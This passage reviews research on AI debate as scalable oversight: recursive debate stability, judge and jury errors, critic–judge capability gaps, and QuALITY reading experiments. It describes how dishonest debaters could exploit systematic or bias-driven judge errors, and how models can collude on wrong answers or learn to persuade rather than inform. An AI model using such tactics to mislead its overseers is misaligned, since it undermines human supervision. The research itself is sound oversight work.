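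Whether harder tasks are less stable depends on what makes them hard. More evidence of the same kind doesn't reduce stability, since a two-thirds majority of 30,000 studies is as stable as a two-thirds majority of 30. A longer chain of necessary steps is less stable in direct proportion to its length. Even when every division is stable, adding levels requires more debates. With a ρ of 4, ten levels would take on the order of a million debates.

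Closely contested questions are also less stable. Li and colleagues contrast a two-thirds majority with a claim that 50 of 99 papers support. The same calculation gives the values for majorities in between.

| Papers in favour, out of 99 | Errors needed to reverse the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

Research questions are often hard because the evidence is nearly balanced, and on such questions the protocol would reject an honest proposer. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that an argument that depends on one paper deserves suspicion when the judgement of each paper is imprecise. But debate would then give no answer on the questions where people may most want one.

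A wide gap in expertise between the debaters and the judge may also make arguments less stable. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more conclusions than they can prove to a layperson with 90% confidence. A physicist may accept in one step what a beginner needs thirty steps to follow, and each extra step could contain an error. If this is typical, arguments about the same question become less stable as the judge becomes weaker.

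*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an essay on using AI to do alignment research, argues that debate and similar methods may also fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If 40 of the 66 favourable papers used the same faulty dataset, counting them as 40 separate findings would be a mistake. The low value of ρ would not prevent this mistake, because both protocols take the rule for combining subclaims as given. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the question of when real debates are stable as an open problem.

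### Errors that a dishonest debater can predict

Both protocols also assume that the human judge is right about the last claim. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the judge as giving variable answers, and a protocol can correct for random variation by asking the judge enough times. Repeated asking doesn't correct systematic errors, as when the judge always misread one number in the list.

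According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows how such errors could let a dishonest debater win even when the critic picks the right claim. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about a simpler case, in which a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes and the rebuttal depends on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

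Long arguments make this easier. If people consistently misjudge one claim in 1,000, an argument with 1,000 randomly chosen claims has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. A dishonest debater would look for such claims, which is why Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge's average accuracy matters less than accuracy on the claims an adversary can reach. People's errors are also partly predictable. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that rhetoric designed to exploit known biases moved human verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it.

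Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a remedy. If seven jurors are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. On a claim that 60% of people get wrong, a random jury of seven is wrong 71% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. A dishonest debater would look for such claims. Adding jurors therefore helps only if enough of them do not share the common mistake. Carro and colleagues have begun to test juries with human members.

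The same problem is worse in juries of language models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how far jurors' errors coincide, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Juries of Qwen3 models scored 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark, and juries of MiniMax models 0.66 to 0.71. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when they all received the same prompt.

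Another option, suggested by Buhl and colleagues, is to let debaters block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. The honest debater could then steer the argument away from the judge's weaknesses, but only those someone has already identified. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of making debate safe.

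## The case that the gap between critic and judge decides

Task size matters both for splitting a long computation in half and for hiding an error in a long argument. Elasky and colleagues propose a condition they call a usable advantage. The critic must classify answers better than the judge, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The condition does not include task size or difficulty.

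### Five pairs of models

In each test, a judge decided whether a stronger model's answer was correct. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic read it, decided whether to agree and explained why. Both then made two more speeches before the judge accepted or rejected the solution. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer faced no critic. The judge could always see the whole problem.

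The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid if every cell matched the answer.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which starts from a score for each kind of answer:

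F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For correct answers, a hit is a correct answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer it accepts, and a miss is a correct answer it rejects. For incorrect answers, a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct answer it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, accuracy is 60%, but F1 is 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is 0.375. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

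| Debater | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61.5 | 77.3 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.1 | 73.9 | 0 |

Debate helped three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two, though the experiment could have missed gains below about 3 to 5 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build an independent check, which made the judge reject good solutions in consultancy. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the gain fell to 7 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer figure.

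A debate researcher worried in an online discussion that macro-F1 might overstate debate's advantage, because it favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. The authors replied that, for the larger Qwen pair, random judges who accepted answers as often as the real ones would have scored 49.8 in debate and 48.7 in consultancy, a difference of about 1 point. Plain accuracy also rose, by 8 points for that pair and 11 for each of the puzzle pairs.

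### What the critic contributed

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 18% under consultancy to 8% under debate for the Gemini pair, from 28% to 19% for the Opus pair and from 16% to 9% for the larger Qwen pair. The share that rejected a right answer barely changed. This matters for training because rewarding a model for wrong answers teaches it to produce more of them, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

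In the Opus pair, the proposer's speeches and the critic's objections affected the judge differently. When the judge saw only the proposed grid, 21% of its verdicts rejected a right answer and 16% accepted a wrong one. Adding the proposer's explanation cut wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful acceptances to 28%, because a clear explanation makes both good and bad rules easier to believe. Adding a critic lowered wrongful acceptances to 19%, and wrongful rejections stayed rare.

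On the two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. The score rose by a statistically insignificant 2 points for the larger pair and fell by 6 for the smaller, so a second advocate, longer transcripts and more computation do not explain debate's gains on these pairs. The team did not run this control on the puzzles.

The later speeches also added little. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its verdicts matched those of the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions in the three pairs that gained. For the Gemini pair, one critique per puzzle cost $0.13, against $0.49 for the full exchange. These results come from labelling answers with fixed models, so extra rounds may still be useful in training.

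### A usable advantage

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the three pairs that gained from the two that didn't. The debaters' lead over their judges in solving problems didn't explain the difference. The larger Qwen and gpt-oss debaters each solved about 9 percentage points more of the programming problems than their judges, but only the Qwen pair gained. Checking was easier than solving for the models in all five pairs, so that didn't explain the difference either.

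The difference was in the critic's lead over the judge in classifying answers when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. The critics' published error rates imply the leads below, although Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss figure as only slightly negative. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Critic's lead in macro-F1 | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate |
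|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 14 | 18 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 16 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 14 | 19 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 1 | −6 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0 | 1 | 67% | 53% |

The lead separates the successes from the failures but does not predict the size of the gain, since the Opus pair had the smallest lead and the largest gain of the three successes. In every pair, the two parts of the condition either both held or both failed, so these data cannot show whether one part alone would be enough. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis.

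Two transcripts illustrate what they mean by checking. One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the missing limit. The judge rederived the limit, then tried a three-node tree, whose subtree sizes must add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The program allowed a total of 3, so the judge rejected it.

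In the other transcript, the gpt-oss critic warned that a program would fail when the input was 0. It was right about the failure but misstated what the program would print. The judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A critic that knows the right verdict may still fail to get the judge to reach it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the fixed judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdict too rarely.

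The evidence that successful judges check the critic's answers is weaker than the table suggests. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, and no human verified a sample of its labels. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score also ended within about 3 points of the critic's, as it would if the judge simply copied the critic. In a June forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop arises because critics err more on harder questions. But the authors conclude that the judge is probably just accepting the critic's answers without checking them, which fits poorly with the second half of their condition.

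If the judge does copy the critic, the first half of the condition is nearly true by definition, because debate then scores the same as the critic and its gain over the unaided judge equals the critic's lead. The condition is still useful to a developer, who could measure that lead on a small labelled sample before running debates, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. But copying makes debate less reassuring as a safety method, because a judge who copies an honest critic would presumably copy a dishonest one too.

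### The mathematics results

The June post added three pairs tested on competition mathematics, with more than 700 problems each. In May, the authors had avoided mathematics problems graded by their final answer because a critic could approve a faulty argument that happened to reach the right number.

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
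| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes, which brings the total to five of eight. The gpt-oss pair had failed on code, so the same two models can benefit on one kind of task and not on another.

But consultancy was a poor baseline here. The consultant's speeches persuaded judges to accept wrong answers, so all three judges did better with the answer alone. Compared with judging the answer alone, debate scored 5 points higher for the larger Qwen pair, the same for gpt-oss and 5 points lower for the smaller Qwen pair. Only one of the three mathematics pairs, then, clearly benefited from having a critic. The three successful pairs on code and puzzles beat the answer-only judge by 15 to 19 points.

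### When both debaters are wrong

Critics can also be wrong, so a judge may face two confident models that are both wrong. Elasky and Nakasako ran into this problem in experiments published in February 2026. Two debaters each wrote and defended their own solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The team also ran versions with one proposer and a critic. Across 16 comparisons covering both formats, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and did better in one.

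The worst result came from the GPT-5 models on BigCodeBench+, a repaired set of Python programming tasks. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after two separate consultancies and 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that because each debater answers the other's objections, the judge concludes that at least one of them must be right.

They also compared each verdict with the judge's verdict after seeing only the two solutions. Across all questions, not just those where both debaters were wrong, consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of the changes after debate, 76% were for the worse, so in every 100 questions debate made about 16 correct verdicts wrong and corrected about five wrong ones.

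Cases where both debaters are wrong should become more common as tasks get harder. If two debaters make independent errors and each is right 90% of the time, both are wrong on 1% of questions. That rises to 16% if each is right 60% of the time, and to 49% if each is right 30% of the time. Debaters that are copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which raises these figures. In the February experiments, both GPT-5 solutions were right in 82% of rounds on the programming tasks but 44% on ARC-AGI, an earlier set of grid puzzles. For Qwen, the shares were 67% and 6%.

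With a single proposer, the equivalent failure is a critic endorsing a wrong answer. The error rates in the May paper imply that critics endorsed between about a fifth and a half of the wrong answers they saw. The Opus critic, whose pair gained most from debate, endorsed half.

Elasky and colleagues later blamed faulty tests for debate's poor results on the programming tasks. They reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench and found problems in 57%. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and the last. For January 1 to January 10, both debaters produced ten entries, but the test required nine. The judge accepted both solutions, and the test marked both as wrong. Some of the verdicts counted as debate misleading the judge may therefore have been correct.

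Faulty programming tests can't explain all of debate's poor results, however. In the two-proposer format, debate did significantly worse than consultancy in six of eight comparisons. Only four of the eight used programming tasks, so at least two of the losses came from the grid puzzles, which have one fixed answer each. The size of the effect on code is now uncertain, but the risk that both debaters are wrong remains.

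### A critic who may agree

The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that the experiment was a "scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with some extra structure, rather than adversarial debate. The critic thinks privately before deciding whether to agree, and both debaters can read that reasoning afterwards. Debate exists to supervise models that may try to mislead the judge, and an experiment with a helpful critic does not test whether the judge would cope with a hostile one.

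The instructions support this description, because they told the models that they were in a collaborative code review, that both could win, and that a critic who attacked a correct solution would lose. By contrast, in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the opponent always had to attack the answer the proposer chose.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was not adversarial. They let the critic agree so that the comparison would be fair to open consultancy, where nobody has to defend a position they think is wrong. They plan to train models in both adversarial and cooperative games. In the cooperative game, the debaters would compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, they would earn nothing if their answer is right and both lose reward if it is wrong.

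That penalty depends on somebody noticing that both debaters are wrong. Without an answer key, the judge would have to notice, and the February judge did worst when both debaters were wrong. Until the rule has been tried, there is little reason to expect it to stop two models from agreeing on a wrong answer that the judge finds convincing.

Training may also turn a cooperative critic into an adversary. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues prompted one critic to put truth first and confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it more when the judge rejected the proposer's answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. Preliminary runs that allowed draws, or used a critic that did not learn, performed no better than training with the judge alone. So the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments may not resemble one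 that adversarial training would produce.

Separate evidence suggests that forcing models to defend fixed positions can make a weak judge less accurate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested weak judges on difficult academic questions where two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges chose correctly 49.2% of the time when the models had to keep their original answers, and 62.1% when the models could look for the source of their disagreement and change sides. In a comparison using one pair of debaters, only the weakest judges benefited from letting the models change sides, and stronger judges did slightly better with fixed sides.

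The judges contributed little to this improvement. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. Trusting the better of the two models would have given 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer, but their questions always began with one model right, so their results don't show what would happen when both start out wrong.

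### Can the gap be told apart from difficulty?

The five pairs alone don't show whether the critic's lead matters more than difficulty. Both pairs tested on the harder puzzles gained, but only one of the three tested on the programming problems did, so the results also fit the view that debate helps more on harder tasks.

The programming results count against that reading. All three pairs worked on the same problems, and the only pair to gain had the judge that could solve the most alone (65%, compared with 59% and 52% for the other two). If the gain depended on how hard the judge found the problems, the pairs with weaker judges should have gained more.

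In a more direct test, Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and had it judge the existing transcripts.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
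| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The stronger judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate. The gain from debate fell by three-quarters on identical problems, which is good evidence that the gap between critic and judge has an effect apart from difficulty. A better prompt also narrowed the gap, by making the judge less dependent on the critic. The comparison covers one family of models and one kind of task, but it is the clearest separation of gap from difficulty in these experiments.

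Difficulty can still matter, because it can change the gap between critic and judge. Suppose that a critic classifies 95% of answers correctly on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, while the judge manages 90% and 55%. The critic's lead grows from 5 points to 25, so debate can help more on the hard questions. If the critic also falls to 55% on those, it can't help the judge. The claim that the gap decides is therefore compatible with debate helping more on harder tasks, provided that critics lose accuracy more slowly than judges do.

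Elasky and colleagues did not test whether a problem's difficulty predicted when debate changed the verdict. The February experiments did sort questions by difficulty. On the hardest questions, answers were 18.4 points more accurate under debate with one proposer than under consultancy, but the judge's verdicts were more accurate under consultancy at every level of difficulty.

A large gap can also leave the judge unable to use what the debaters know. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters, with several weaker models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, one of the weakest judges, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other commercial models showed no significant change. Human non-experts, who also knew much less than the debaters, improved. The experiment shows that widening the gap is not enough to make debate help,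 and that two judges who both know much less than the debaters can respond to the same kind of argument in opposite ways. It does not directly test the usable-advantage condition, because Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side and did not measure how often judges checked its claims.

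## How much of the early benefit came from hiding the text from the judge

Researchers can give debaters an advantage over the judge without using a stronger model, by showing the debaters something the judge can't see. Most debate experiments between 2018 and 2024 did this, because few AI systems could yet outreason a person. Irving and colleagues described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". A debate can help such a judge by revealing missing evidence, or by improving the judge's reasoning about evidence the judge already has. If the early gains came mostly from revealing missing evidence, we can infer little from them about tasks where the judge can see everything but can't follow the reasoning.

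In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small classifier trained on random pixels, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. The large gains came from a version in which the liar had to name one false digit at the start and defend it. In another version, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could switch to a different false digit during the game.

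| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment accounts for about two-thirds of the gain at four pixels and about half at six. With commitment, debate helped more at four pixels, where the judge saw less, than at six. Without it, the gain was smaller at four pixels (11.5 points) than at six (15 points).

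The rules also let debaters reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater defending a 5 could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. In the six-pixel game, successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single honest helper, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from having an opponent and how much came from well-chosen pixels.

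### A reading test without the text

From 2022, much of the research used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them science fiction stories. On the hard questions, most people chose wrongly after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone who had unlimited time chose correctly. Debate experiments usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. For example, one question asks what mainly concerns an alien ship that has trapped some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer is that bounty hunters are waiting for them, although the story doesn't mention any.

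In most of these experiments, the debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Software checks each quotation against the story and marks the genuine ones, so debaters can't pass off invented quotations as real, though they can still leave evidence out.

Hiding the story makes the judge artificially weak, because the judge could answer most of the questions by reading it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), model judges scored 92.5% with the story and 48% without it, which is no better than guessing.

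The first two debate experiments on QuALITY let judges look at the story, but only briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question. For each question, the workers had the story alone, the story with short excerpts that professional writers had chosen to support each answer, or the story with both the excerpts and the writers' arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments.

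One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to add rebuttals in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also picked the 16 best judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain when unsure.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
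|---|---|---|---|
| Story and excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, excerpts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The arguments had no statistically significant effect. When the team changed the scoring to penalize wrong answers more heavily, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still didn't help. A small benefit could easily go undetected with 16 judges. Still, both experiments gave judges the same excerpts with and without the arguments, which separated the effect of the arguments from that of the evidence. The first showed that excerpts helped, and neither found that arguments added anything.

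### Hiding the story completely

Michael and colleagues got a positive result in 2023, after they stopped judges from seeing the story at all. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for every extra round. The researchers ran the same test with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, always with human judges.

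| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 experts | 78% | 80% |

Debate led by 10 points (p = 0.04) with human debaters but had no advantage with GPT-4 debaters. In the human debates, the average judge reached a verdict after seeing only 3.5% of the story.

Unlike the judges in the 2022 experiments, those in Michael and colleagues' study could not read the story but could ask questions and prolong the debate. Khan and colleagues later found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. Hiding the story is therefore the most likely reason the results differed.

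The baseline had also changed. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with showing the judge evidence but no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of cases. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

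GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. Its debates contained about 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 in the human debates, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Consultancy was hard for debate to beat because the dishonest consultant was so weak.

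### What more persuasive debaters learned to do

For debate to work as a training method, debaters who get better at winning should also make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, looked for this effect while training versions of Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other's arguments. The debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer, while the judge learned from the correct answers.

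On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the question and the two options stayed at about 67%, so debate's lead grew from 6 points to 11. The increase came from training the judge, since each figure averages over the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

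Khan and colleagues found that the judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly through best-of-N, which meant sampling up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge found most convincing. This selection never used the correct answers. Twenty debaters of varying strength played a tournament, and each then debated a copy of itself on new questions.

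The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The human judges came close to the accuracy of people who could read the story. The model judges closed about 60% of the gap.

Most of the early benefit seems to have come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested versions in which the debaters could submit only arguments, only quotations, or both. Model judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it let the dishonest debater explain the evidence away. In a survey of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause, in 67% of cases, was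 that the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages.

The stronger debaters also used more and longer genuine quotations. Much of the persuasive skill that made judges more accurate was therefore skill at finding the right passage. This could explain why more rounds didn't help, since a good quotation in the opening statement can be enough for the judge to answer the question.

Stronger model judges gained more from debate than weaker ones. Hiding the story leaves every judge equally ignorant of it, and a more capable judge makes better use of the quotations. This result therefore need not conflict with the idea that debate helps most when the judge is far behind the debaters.

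### Two advocates who never answer each other

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a debater and tested which part of a debate helps the judge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of earlier debates, then trained it further with a modified form of DPO. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

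Standard DPO uses only the fact that one output in a pair is better than the other. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. At each of its turns, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Let C₀ and C₁ be the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side after the first and second speech. The training target was then

chance of preferring the first speech = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₀ − C₁)))

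where γ, which was 7 for debate, sets how much a difference in confidence counts. If the judge ends up 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is about 80%. If the two figures are 62% and 60%, the target is about 53%, so a near tie teaches the model very little. Each debate produced three pairs of speeches, and each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs.

The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against its pre-DPO version, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants given the same kind of training became more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. The debater learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

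Arnesen and colleagues then had a different model, GPT-4o, judge the same debaters and consultants. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit quirks of one judge, while the debaters had learned something more general.

To find out why debate beat consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger baselines. In one, the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately, and the team averaged the results. In the other, the judge read both consultants' cases together, but neither consultant had seen the other's.

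| What the judge read | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | |
| Two consultants, assessed separately | 72% | 4 points |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% | 3 points |
| Two debaters | 77% | 2 points |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing a case for each answer. Rebuttals can explain at most the other two, and probably less, because the debaters had also learned to quote more than the consultants. Judges were just as accurate when each debater spoke only once and could not reply to the other. The judges in this experiment therefore gained little or nothing from rebuttals, although Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because an opponent exposes false claims.

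The results are also relevant to whether debate helps more with harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues counted a question as easy if the debater model, before DPO, chose the right side to defend, which it did 66% of the time.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Two debaters | 82.5% | 65.7% |
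| Debate's lead over one consultant | 9.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Debate's lead over two consultants | 0.3 points | 3.7 points |

Compared with one consultant, debate gained 9 points on both easy and hard questions, so it removed a smaller share of the errors on the hard ones (21%, versus 34% on the easy ones). Compared with two consultants, debate had a larger lead on the hard questions. This could mean something specific to debate matters more when questions are hard, but the difference is small and there were only about 150 hard questions.

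### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether the results on QuALITY carried over to other kinds of task, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three of the datasets had a text that only the debaters could read. In one of these, the questions were about graduate-level science and the text was an expert's explanation of the answer. In the other six datasets, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Five of those covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, advanced science, and school mathematics in which the judge chose between two short programs. The sixth used questions with images.

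In the main experiments, the debaters were always Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was one of four models. Debate beat consultancy with assigned sides on every type of task. How debate compared with an unaided judge depended on how strong the judge was and whether the task included a text hidden from the judge.

| Judge, from weakest to strongest | Debate against judge alone, hidden text | Debate against judge alone, nothing hidden (text tasks) |
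|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (similar strength) | Better | Slightly better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But all four judges did better when they could read the text themselves than when they relied on a debate. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro could already answer as well as the debaters. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference compared with answering alone (p = 0.11).

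A separate test compared five debaters of varying strength. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on the hidden-text tasks, as Khan and colleagues had found, but there was little sign of this on the text tasks with nothing hidden. Neither extra rounds nor choosing the best of four speeches had much effect on accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, 12 of them on logic problems. In 11 of those 12, the judge had made a logical mistake, often even though the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. Errors in the QuALITY debates mostly happened because the honest debater had not shown the judge the right passage.

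In open consultancy, the consultants chose the right answer to defend on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. Judges usually agreed with them, and on the hidden-text tasks this made the judges more accurate than they were after debates in which one side chose its answer. However, judges were just as likely to agree when the consultant was wrong. In debate they accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones, which is an advantage for training that overall accuracy doesn't show.

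Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions directly but seldom to assess debates. The debaters had no training in debate either. Without such training, debate gave these models little help with reasoning, and the experiments did not test how much training might help.

### Retrieval or better checking

Most of the early benefit came from retrieving text the judge couldn't see. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, debate raised judge accuracy about 27 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. A single consultant accounted for 18 of those points, adding a second consultant accounted for 7, and everything specific to debate accounted for 2. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were 28 points more accurate with debate than without help, and a single consultant accounted for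 18 of those points.

With their model judges, by contrast, a single consultant added only 6 points, and debate added another 22. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in that experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, including when they were lying. An opponent helps a judge much more when the judge believes whatever it hears, but a second consultant might have given much of the same protection.

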